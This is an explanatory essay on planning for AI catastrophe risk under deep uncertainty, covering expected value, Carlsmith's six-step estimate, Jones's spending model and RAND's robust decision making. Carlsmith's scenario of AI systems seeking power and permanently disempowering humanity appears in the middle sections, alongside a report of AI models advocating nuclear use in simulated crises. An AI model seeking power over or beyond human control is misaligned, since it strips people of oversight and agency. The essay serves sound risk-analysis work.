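# Planning for AI risks over decades and centuries when probabilities and baselines are deeply uncertain

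## The planning problem and what AI planners lack

Long-range planning for AI risk means deciding now what to fund, build or forbid to guard against harms that artificial intelligence may cause decades from now or later. For example, a government might have to fix a twenty-year programme against AI catastrophe this year, with a single budget. The money could go to research on controlling advanced systems, to inspectors with the legal power to shut a data centre, to hospitals and power grids that staff can run by hand, or to a small team that watches for warning signs while the treasury holds the rest in reserve. Some of these take ten years to build, so waiting is also a choice. When ministers ask how likely the catastrophe is, what it would look like and which spending would reduce the danger most, their advisers give contradictory answers.

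The example is invented, but the US Congress set a similar task in 2022, when it required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the resulting report from the American policy research organisation RAND, covers asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI. For every hazard except AI, the researchers could point to a physical record or a well-understood mechanism. For AI, they found little empirical evidence about likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to use instead.

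### Four ways of not knowing

An adviser who tells the ministers "we don't know" could mean several things, and they call for different responses.

The mildest case is known risk, where planners can list the outcomes and justify a probability for each. Supervolcanoes come close, because planners can use the odds of an eruption even though nobody can predict the year. Geologists have identified 47 eruptions of the largest class, most recently in New Zealand 26,000 years ago, and Willis and colleagues estimate the chance of another at roughly one in 15,000 a year.

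Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, planners can list the possible outcomes but cannot justify any probabilities for them. The direct effects of nuclear war, for example, are well understood, but estimates of its probability this century range from negligible to above 80 per cent, and Willis and colleagues regard the true figure as unknowable.

Unawareness means that some possible outcomes are missing from a planner's list because nobody has thought of them. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country prepared for one. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that those preparations failed to anticipate the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms. Doctors had long known of other diseases that spread this way, but the plan omitted the possibility,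 which left planners in much the same position as if nobody had thought of it.

Deep uncertainty, finally, is when the people making a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. An existential catastrophe caused by AI is an example. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put its probability at 25 per cent and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that experts also disagree about which events would lead to which in the scenarios. Even people who agreed on all of that might disagree about how much weight to give a small chance of a vast harm compared with harms happening today.

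These conditions overlap, and an AI programme has to deal with all of them at once. Lohn notes that cyber intrusions are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. At the other extreme, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that advanced AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty because nobody can complete the list of things that could go wrong. A planner who divides 100 per cent of the probability among five disasters leaves none for a sixth. Adding an "everything else" category helps only a little, because nobody can say what loss to assign to it.

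None of this makes a catastrophe improbable. Willis and colleagues warn against mistaking low confidence in an estimate for a low probability. A busy minister could easily make that mistake.

### What a baseline does for a planner

A baseline is a measured record of a quantity, such as sea level, that people use to judge change and as the starting point for projections. For example, suppose a flood agency has a hundred years of readings from a town's river gauge, and the water passed five metres in ten of those years (the figures are invented).

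The agency can use the record to estimate that the chance of five-metre water next year is about one in ten. If most of the ten high years fall in the last thirty, it has reason to think the chance is rising. Engineers can also model how rain in the hills raises the water level in the town, which streets flood and what the repairs cost, and adjust the model until it agrees with the recorded readings. To test the model before construction starts, they can leave the worst past flood out of their calculations, feed in that week's rainfall and check whether the model predicts which streets flooded.

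Flood planners also face uncertainty, because a century of readings probably contains no thousand-year flood and a warming climate makes the older readings a poorer guide. Climate planners face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Willis and colleagues judge near-term temperature predictions robust and those for later decades less certain. Still, both groups have defined quantities to track and can usually say roughly how wrong they might be.

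Baselines can come from evidence that predates instruments and living memory. The baseline for supervolcanoes comes from the rock record, although erosion and burial have destroyed part of it. Baselines also take work to build. Carpenter and colleagues use the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage is and how to detect it, so the open question is how often this drug causes it at a given dose. Medicine took more than a century to build the shared vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let people count and compare harms. On this account, AI planners lack baselines partly because nobody has yet had time to do the equivalent work.

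### How much of this AI planners have

AI planners have some of the data they need for a starting point. Analysts can count chips, spending and the computing power used to train a model, and testers can score what the finished model can do. Incident databases hold a growing number of smaller failures. But these records cover only a short period and include very little about AI's effects on society.

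The first problem is linking capability to harm. Lohn gives the example of simulated crises in which AI models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. To turn that alarming measurement into an estimate of risk, an analyst would need figures that nobody has on how real crises will develop, how far a many-sided world resembles the two-sided contest in the simulation, and how readily leaders would defer to a machine on such a question.

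Other industries have estimated risks without a long record of past failures. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure. The analyst starts with an event such as damage to the core, works backwards through the combinations of broken components and human errors that could cause it, estimates the probability of each, and combines them. This method doesn't require a long history of reactor accidents if there are failure records for parts such as valves and pumps.

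The method used for reactors requires analysts to identify in advance the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that this is possible for reactors and aircraft but not for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities, work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. They report no consensus on the best available method for modelling AI risk. But they describe one adaptation of the reactor method that they consider defensible. It takes assessors through a structured search for hazards and produces broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. Planners therefore have several partial models of how AI could cause harm, but no agreement about which to trust.

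*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) examines nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and finds that each field combines firm guarantees against the unacceptable event with probability estimates for everything else. It argues that capability tests alone cannot replace a worked-out path from hazard to harm. Guarantees are also hard to obtain, because developers produce current models through an opaque optimisation process and do not specify their behaviour by hand. AI planners are therefore short of both guarantees and probability estimates.

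AI planners have no past catastrophe to check their models against. Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined, and the largest AI harms all fall outside the observed group. They propose to enlarge the imagined group by pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters. They also warn of what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event seen so far is the worst possible. A flood agency can make this mistake too, but it can usually correct it after the next flood, with bearable damage. AI planners might not discover the mistake until a catastrophe happens.

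Some writers conclude that governments should stop waiting for a probability estimate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that oversight cannot rely solely on probabilistic risk assessment, and that regulators should ask whether the uncertainty is large enough to justify sustained attention. This is a reasonable case for studying the hazard, but it gives the ministers much less help in dividing a twenty-year budget between inspectors and hospitals.

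### What a longer horizon adds

Forecasters can estimate the odds of a large asteroid strike about as well for the year 2126 as for next year, because the process behind the strikes is steady. AI is harder to predict over long periods because it is changing, and people are changing it on purpose.

Small errors therefore grow. Suppose one analyst estimates that a dangerous ability is improving by 20 per cent a year and another estimates 30 per cent (invented figures again). After two years their forecasts differ by about a sixth, which hardly anyone would notice. After twenty years they differ fivefold, and after a century, if growth could last that long, about three-thousandfold. Errors also occur together. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) separates missing data, faulty measurement and unreliable sources, and notes that they compound. For example, an analyst can be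 unsure how unreliable a source is, and also unsure how that source bears on the next one.

Institutions and values also change. A twenty-year programme will outlast several governments and perhaps the ministry that runs it. Willis and colleagues say that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends partly on human decisions about safety and use, so forecasting the hazard requires forecasting policy, including policy made in response to the forecast. The people who live with the results may also rank safety, wealth and liberty differently from those who signed the plan.

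Planners also wait a long time for feedback. The UK's pandemic plans went twelve years before COVID-19 tested them, and by then it was late to discover the gap. Planners learn very little from the quiet years in between. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99 per cent likely if the yearly chance were one in a thousand, and almost certain if it were one in 100,000. After a quiet decade, the ministers therefore cannot tell which probability is right, or whether their programme did any good.

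A government can avoid these problems by looking less far ahead. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors rate below a one-in-100,000-year likelihood. This probably makes the remaining estimates more reliable. But if a protection takes ten years to build, work on it has to begin before the assessment would include the hazard it guards against.

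### Decades and centuries

Planning for decades differs from planning for centuries. Over twenty or thirty years, many of today's institutions will still exist, some present trends may continue, and officials who made a mistake may still be around to correct it. Planners can therefore ask what might happen and who would respond.

Over two hundred years, planners lose those supports. The field of AI is about seventy years old, so no trend within it covers as long a period as they would need to predict. The remaining question is mostly whether something done now would still make a difference after everything around it had changed. The usual candidate for such a lasting effect is lock-in, a state of affairs that, once reached, lasts for a very long time and is hard to reverse. For example, a government could use AI to make its own removal impossible.

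A hazard can be near-term and still have permanent effects. Human extinction, for example, might happen within the thirty years that Congress asked about, and its effects would last forever. Planners should therefore consider when an event might happen separately from how long its effects would last. Someone who refuses to forecast the year 2200 may still have strong reasons to care about what could become permanent by 2040.

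There are six main views on what the government should do.

- Some decision theorists hold that any choice implies a judgement about likelihoods, so planners should estimate the probabilities openly and pick the action with the best expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- Advocates of robust planning would give up looking for the best forecast and choose a plan that performs acceptably across a wide range of scenarios, even if it is best in none.
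- If the worst outcome is ruinous or irreversible, say the defenders of precaution, guarding against it should come first.
- Adaptive planners prefer to commit to a few steps now and to fix in advance the signals at which the plan will change.
- Others would put the money into general resilience, such as food reserves and working institutions, because it helps in catastrophes that nobody has predicted.
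- Sceptics doubt that anyone can tell whether an action today will leave the world better or worse in a hundred years, and they would let nearer effects decide.

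## The case for estimating probabilities anyway

Decision theorists who would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, even without a record to measure it from, use a simple formula to compare actions. For each action, planners list the scenarios that could follow, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results:

EV(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × V(a, s)

Here, a is an action, s is a scenario, P(s | a) is the probability of that scenario if the government takes the action, and V(a, s) is the value of the result, including the cost of the action.

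For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost £10 trillion and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and a £10 billion inspection programme would cut that chance by a tenth, to 4.5 per cent (all figures are invented). The programme would reduce the expected loss from £500 billion to £450 billion, an expected net saving of £40 billion after paying for the inspections. If it always removes a tenth of the risk, it breaks even when the original probability is 1 per cent.

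### Every choice implies some odds

A minister might refuse to fund the inspectors on the grounds that nobody can know the probability. But if she accepts the other figures, refusing is the better choice only when the probability is below 1 per cent, so by refusing she implicitly assumes that it is. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that people who try to influence the future often make such bets, even without making an explicit forecast. If the minister writes her odds down, her officials can ask what evidence she has and whether she would accept the same odds for a pandemic.

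In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage gave this argument a mathematical form. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, earlier theorists had to take part of the answer for granted. One approach assumed that people value money in a fixed way, and worked out their probabilities from the bets they would accept. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed known probabilities and worked out utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Savage derived both from a person's preferences between actions. His proof needs those preferences to meet several conditions, or axioms:

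- The person can compare any two actions (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C.
- If two actions have the same result when some event doesn't happen, only their results when it does happen affect the choice between them. This is the sure-thing principle. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property whichever party won the next election, and who should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.
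- How a person ranks outcomes doesn't depend on which event produces them, and which of two events they would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The person cares about some outcomes more than others, and can divide the possibilities so finely that changing the outcome in any one small piece would not reverse a clear preference.

Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had a single probability for each event and were maximising expected utility. An official could find the minister's probability of a serious AI accident within ten years by offering her a choice between two bets. She wins a prize in the first if the accident happens, and the same prize in the second if she draws a red ball from a bag of a hundred. If she is indifferent between the bets when twelve balls are red, her probability is 12 per cent.

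The most disputed condition is completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that it holds automatically if "preference" just means what a person chooses, because the minister has to choose something. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and she may have no such judgement about hospitals and inspectors. Some theorists would let her use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that even if she meets every condition, the probabilities Savage's method assigns to her might not match her actual beliefs.

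Savage's conditions also don't determine which probability the minister should use. A planner can satisfy all of them whether she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent or 25 per cent. The method also requires a complete set of possible states of the world, which planners facing unawareness don't have. Savage therefore gives the minister a good reason to make her probabilities explicit and consistent, but she needs another way to make them accurate.

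### Building a number without a record

The Reactor Safety Study split a catastrophe into steps, and Carlsmith did the same for one in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He estimated the probability of each of six steps, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six estimates.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. Carlsmith published their May 2023 estimates beside his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

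| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Carlsmith, 2021 | His running product | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% |
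| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith had no accident record to draw on, so he gave reasons for each figure. For example, he put the chance of strong incentives to build systems that can plan and understand strategy at 80 per cent, because many useful tasks seem to require them. The other 20 per cent covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do those tasks instead. He put the chance of humans losing power at only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and people could survive and respond to that.

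The table also shows that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. The fifth step makes the largest difference. If Carlsmith had used their 5 per cent there and kept his other figures, his total would have fallen from 5.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. A government that agrees with the superforecasters should therefore ask what they think would contain the damage, and whether anyone is funding it. The sixth step is harder to settle with evidence, because Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of ethics.

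Multiplying many steps can also mislead. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to imagine that all the earlier steps have really happened, so they may set the later probabilities too low. Forecasters also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to reduce the final probability. And a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips one of the steps, so he treats his product as a lower bound. The superforecasters said 1 per cent when they estimated the whole chain directly, but multiplying their median for each step gives about 0.2 per cent. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

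Some critics think the chain should run the other way, because safety may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe requires all five of a set of independent safeguards to work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of working (invented figures). The chance that at least one fails is 41 per cent. Planners can check whether the framing changes their estimate by working out the same risk both ways. Carlsmith tried several versions of his argument, including one with three steps, and got about 5 per cent each time. But he had adjusted his figures to agree with one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that the framing doesn't matter.

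In May 2022, little more than a year after giving his estimate of 5 per cent, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 per cent. In 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future, without the 2070 deadline he had used before. The quick increase suggests that the original 5 per cent was fragile, but because he had published it, readers could see the change and argue about it.

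### How a small yearly risk adds up

A yearly risk that looks negligible can become large over decades or centuries. If the chance of catastrophe is r each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Over a century, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent becomes about 9.5 per cent, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent becomes 63 per cent. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent by 2070, spread evenly over the years from 2021, is about 0.1 per cent a year.

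The calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. If a risk of 0.1 per cent a year halved every decade, the total over a century would be only about 2 per cent. Planners estimating the risk over a century therefore need to consider how the yearly risk will change, as well as how large it is now. The calculation also shows the value of a lasting improvement. A government that permanently cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe this century by more than four percentage points.

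### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses expected value to estimate a national budget for AI safety. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual American GDP per person of about $85,000.

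In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Society should keep adding to the safety budget until another dollar there is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Jones estimates the share of income to spend on safety by multiplying three quantities: the percentage fall in extinction risk from spending 1 per cent more on safety, the extinction risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries cautious figures of 0.01, 1 per cent and 180. Their product is 0.018, which means spending nearly 2 per cent of income on safety.

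His main estimate is much higher because it assumes spending reduces the risk more effectively. He keeps the starting risk at 1 per cent and supposes that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He gives no weight to people who are not yet born. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If future people together count as much as everyone alive today, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP.

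Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including starting risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With his main assumptions about everything else, the best level of spending is zero when the risk is 0.1 per cent.

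Jones got the 8.1 per cent figure by working out the best budget for each simulated world, as if people there knew the risk and how well spending would work, and then averaging those budgets. Ministers have to set one budget without knowing which world they are in, so the figure doesn't quite answer their question. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion pounds of safety work removes, and the model's assumption about this affects the answer as much as the risk does. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. His model still gives good reason to think that a 1 per cent risk would justify a large budget if useful work is available. It treats safety spending as one total, so ministers would need separate estimates to divide the money between inspectors and hospitals.

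### When the numbers favour stopping

Some people who want governments to halt AI development think catastrophe is likely. Even when they express this as a demand, they are making a claim about probability. They think the expected harm of going ahead is greater than the benefits people would lose by waiting. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent will usually reach that conclusion more readily than someone who puts it at 1 per cent, although it also depends on how much safer a delay would make the technology.

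Carlsmith believes that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, don't currently justify the risk of building it. He supports coordinated limits to stop anyone from building it until researchers know much more about how to do so safely. But he doesn't think one company should necessarily stop on its own, because others might continue. The expected value of a halt therefore depends on who takes part, so planners would have to estimate the chance that rivals comply.

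### False precision

Critics object that a figure such as 5 per cent makes a guess look like a measurement. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. When he replaced his figures with low and high ones, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He suspects that very specific visions of the future are usually wrong, and notes that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

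Carlsmith replies that vague words are worse. Two people can agree that there is a "significant risk" while one means 1 per cent and the other means 50. His 5 per cent estimate gave critics something definite to dispute. A reader of the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* objected that it implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too confident. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, also called the estimate much too low. Jackson and colleagues add that most work on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without probabilities, which makes it hard to decide which protections should come first.

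Planners can also avoid much of the false precision by giving a range and checking whether the decision changes across it. The inspection programme breaks even at a risk of 1 per cent, so a minister who accepts Carlsmith's whole range of 1 to 40 per cent has no reason to reject the programme. If she thinks 0.1 per cent is also plausible, the decision depends on how much weight she gives that figure. This is a limit of the method, but she would face the same difficulty without writing the figures down.

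### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Maximising expected value can also lead to strange choices when a very unlikely outcome is valuable enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a funder can either save a thousand lives for certain or pay for a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a billion billion future lives. The project saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the certain option. If the funder objects that the chance is really one in a quadrillion, the two options become equal, but the project's supporters can restore its lead by claiming that even more lives are at stake. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to follow such calculations however small the probability. It is a serious problem for planners because the answer depends on the probability they are least able to estimate, and no evidence could show whether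 the odds are one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion.

Defenders of expected value reply that the case for AI safety doesn't need such tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent isn't tiny, and Jones finds that a 1 per cent risk justifies large budgets even without counting future generations. This is a good answer for a government deciding on a national programme, but a weaker one for a funder considering a small grant, because the chance that one grant prevents a catastrophe is far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. A project that removes a millionth of a 5 per cent risk has a one-in-twenty-million chance of preventing the catastrophe. A funder who justifies it by counting trillions of future people relies on the kind of calculation that critics distrust.

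One repair could be to ignore any probability below a fixed threshold, such as one in 100,000. But the result then depends on how planners divide up time. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year is well above the threshold, but the same risk per day is about one in 365,000, so planners would ignore it. Another repair is to cap how much value any outcome can have, so that supporters can't win just by claiming larger stakes. Savage's full set of axioms implies such a cap. But someone has to decide how high to set it, and near the cap, saving another billion people would add almost no value.

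## The case for plans that hold up across many futures

Advocates of robust planning think the ministers should compare plans first and argue about probabilities afterwards, if they still need to. An expected-value calculation requires probabilities, and advisers whose estimates differ 250-fold may never agree on them. They might still agree that one plan would do tolerably well no matter whose estimate is right.

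Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, which grew out of an argument there about computer simulations of war. When a British task force set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to use the two months before it arrived to predict the fighting. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. One answer from Robust Decision Making is that planners can use a model too crude to predict a war to find out which assumptions a war plan depends on.

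Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, applied the idea to a whole century. They asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

### Running a plan through many scenarios

Planners first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures they will use to judge success, and the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results. The relationships are usually equations in a computer model. For the twenty-year AI programme, the actions would include hiring inspectors and preparing hospitals. The uncertainties would include how fast AI systems improve and how much warning a disaster gives. The planners would need several measures of success, because some ministers care most about deaths and others about cost or liberty.

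A computer then runs each plan through hundreds to millions of combinations of assumptions. Analysts don't treat any single run as a forecast. Lempert and colleagues want the scenarios to be as varied as the evidence allows, and they think leaving out a scenario that matters is a worse mistake than including an impossible one. Analysts can discard an impossible scenario later if the choice of plan depends on it.

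They also need a standard for deciding whether a plan did well. One option is satisficing, which means setting a threshold t and accepting any result that reaches it. If V(a, s) is again the value of action a in scenario s, the action is good enough in that scenario when:

V(a, s) ≥ t

Planners can then measure robustness as the share of scenarios in which the action reaches the threshold. Another option is to use regret, the gap between the result of an action and the best result available in the same scenario:

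Regret(a, s) = maxₐ′ V(a′, s) − V(a, s)

The term a′ can be any action on the list, including a. Lempert and colleagues call a plan robust if its regret is small across a wide range of scenarios and under different measures of success. They sometimes divide regret by the best available result, because falling $100 short matters more when the best plan would have earned $200 than when it would have earned $1 million.

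The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three ways to spend the ministers' budget, with the regret in brackets.

| Scenario | Inspectors | Hospitals and power grids | Split budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes no serious harm | 85 (5) | 90 (0) | 88 (2) |
| A domestic laboratory loses control of a system | 80 (0) | 35 (45) | 65 (15) |
| An AI-assisted attack from abroad disables the grid | 25 (55) | 80 (0) | 65 (15) |

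If the threshold is 60, the split budget is the only plan that passes in all three scenarios. It isn't the best plan in any of them, but its regret never exceeds 15.

The split budget is also the best choice under minimax regret, a rule Savage discussed that picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Savage described several faults in the rule. One improbable scenario can decide the result, and people in a group can manipulate it by misreporting how seriously they take each scenario. Lempert and colleagues therefore look for low regret across many scenarios and don't let the worst one decide the choice.

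### Finding where a plan fails

With three scenarios, the ministers can see at a glance where each plan does badly, but with thousands they need a computer to look for patterns. RAND's researchers call this step scenario discovery. They often use an algorithm called PRIM (the patient rule induction method), which searches for a simple set of conditions that most of the failures share.

Suppose the analysts run the split budget through 1,000 scenarios and it fails in 200 (invented figures). PRIM starts with a "box" containing all 1,000 runs, 20 per cent of which are failures. It then tries cutting a thin slice off each end of each uncertainty's range, such as the 5 per cent of runs with the longest warning times or the 5 per cent with the fastest progress in AI. It makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the remaining runs. The method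 is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little damage. At the end, it tries widening the box again in case it has cut too far.

After many cuts, the box might contain only the runs with less than three years' warning and an attack that starts abroad. If 180 runs meet both conditions and 150 of them are failures, the box's density, the share of its runs that fail, is 83 per cent. Its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, is 75 per cent if there are 200 failures in total. Further cuts would usually raise the density and lower the coverage. The analysts choose a box that contains most of the failures and is still simple enough to explain to a minister in a sentence.

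The ministers now know that the split budget is weak against a sudden attack from abroad. They could add emergency generators to the plan and test it again. Lempert and colleagues would also have the computer search for new scenarios in which the revised plan fails, because people easily convince themselves that a favourite plan works. This may take several rounds, and some weaknesses will probably cost too much to remove.

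In the last step, planners compare what each plan gives up, and they can bring probabilities back in. Suppose the ministers accept the scores in the table and are sure that one of the two disasters will happen. The split budget then has the highest expected value if the chance of the laboratory accident is between 33 and 73 per cent. An official who says 40 per cent and another who says 70 can both support it without settling their disagreement. Someone who says 90 per cent should still prefer the inspectors, but can see how much the case for them depends on that estimate.

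*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes how RAND researchers David Robalino and Lempert used this approach in a study from 2000 to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two. They tested the policies in 1,611 scenarios and narrowed the uncertainties down to the five that mattered most. The combination did better than taxes alone if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and of markets being slow to adopt new technology. People who disagreed about the exact chances could therefore still agree on the policy.

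### A plan for the twenty-first century

Lempert and colleagues chose sustainable development as their century-long example, by which they meant raising living standards without ruining the environment people depend on. They adapted a simple computer model called Wonderland, which links the economy, population and environment of the rich "North" and the poorer "South". The uncertain inputs included economic growth, the environment's resilience, and how fast innovation would cut pollution per unit of output. Lempert's team also varied how well future governments could notice problems and respond.

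That last uncertainty affects any plan for a century, because later generations will make most of the decisions. Lempert and colleagues therefore compared near-term actions rather than trying to write a hundred-year programme, and they judged those actions partly by the options they would leave people later.

All four measures used to score the results included income per person and length of life, but they gave different weights to the North and South, and to environmental quality. A plan could therefore look good to someone concerned with incomes in rich countries and bad to someone concerned with the whole world's environment.

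The first plans the researchers tested, from Stay the Course through Slight Speed-Up to Crash Effort, fixed the effort to cut pollution in advance. None of them was robust. The researchers then tried plans that set a target for pollution and adjusted policy to meet it. The worst case for one of these, No Increase, led them to keep looking.

The plan they finally preferred, Safety Valve, sets environmental targets for the next ten years and adjusts policy every year to reach them, but relaxes the targets if the cost gets too high. It performed well compared with the alternatives on all four measures across a wide range of scenarios. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends the same kind of mechanism for climate policy, so that governments cut emissions while limiting the cost.

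The researchers then asked a group of RAND colleagues, standing in for the public, to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the plan against those too. The plan still did badly in a few scenarios, and the study describes the bet a government would make by choosing not to protect itself against them.

This is good evidence that planners can use the method to plan over a century, but weak evidence that Safety Valve would work. The researchers first considered only a pollution tax and later added little besides the targets. They said their analysis was too simple to support policy recommendations. All of the plan's successes also occurred in the Wonderland model. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made with these tools, because the tools are too new. Existing studies examine how decision-makers use the tools and what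 they think of them, so they provide little evidence about whether people will be better off in 2100.

### Starting from a best guess

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is another way to look for robust plans. Planners start with a best estimate, û, and ask how wrong it could be before a plan stops being good enough. If U(h, û) contains every value within an error of size h from the estimate, the robustness of action a is:

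ĥ(a) = the largest h for which V(a, u) ≥ t for every u in U(h, û)

For example, an engineer designing a bridge might estimate the strongest wind it will face. She might then prefer a design that survives winds 80 per cent stronger than her estimate over one that survives winds only 30 per cent stronger. She can make this choice without knowing the probability of any particular wind, but she needs a sensible starting estimate, which she can get from weather records.

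AI planners have no agreed estimate of the risk to start from, and the estimate they choose may decide which plan looks robust. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that a small monitoring team is adequate if the risk of catastrophe is below 2 per cent, and a large inspection programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 per cent. If planners start from the sceptics' estimate of 0.1 per cent, the monitoring team remains adequate even if the true risk is almost 20 times higher, while the inspection programme isn't worth its cost even if the estimate is right. If they start from the concerned group's 25 per cent, the monitoring team is inadequate, while the inspection programme remains worth its cost even if the true risk is almost 25 times lower.

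When starting estimates differ this much, planners would do better to test both plans across the whole range, as in Robust Decision Making. Info-gap planners can argue that they only measure errors from a starting estimate and don't have to believe it, which is reasonable when everyone accepts roughly the same estimate.

### Hidden probabilities

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad see the appeal of robustness, since a plan that is best according to one set of probabilities could be disastrous according to another that fits the evidence equally well. But they question whether robust planners do without probabilities. To say that a plan succeeds in most scenarios, planners have to count the scenarios, and if they give each one equal weight, they seem to be treating all of them as equally likely.

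The way analysts spread their scenarios can look like a technical detail, so its effect on the results is easy to miss. Suppose a plan works if dangerous AI is more than 15 years away, and the analysts consider anything from 5 to 50 years plausible (invented figures). If they spread their scenarios evenly over the number of years, the plan works in 78 per cent of them. They could equally well spread them evenly over the speed of progress, from a fiftieth of the distance to dangerous AI each year to a fifth. The range of arrival dates is the same, but the plan now works in only 26 per cent of the scenarios.

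Some robust planners count probability estimates instead of scenarios. They test whether a plan has an acceptable expected value under each estimate that fits the evidence, and prefer plans that pass under more of them. Savage objected that the estimates can be averaged into a single probability. For example, a minister who is equally confident in estimates of 0.1 per cent and 25 per cent can average them to get about 12.5 per cent, and could then use that figure to maximise expected value.

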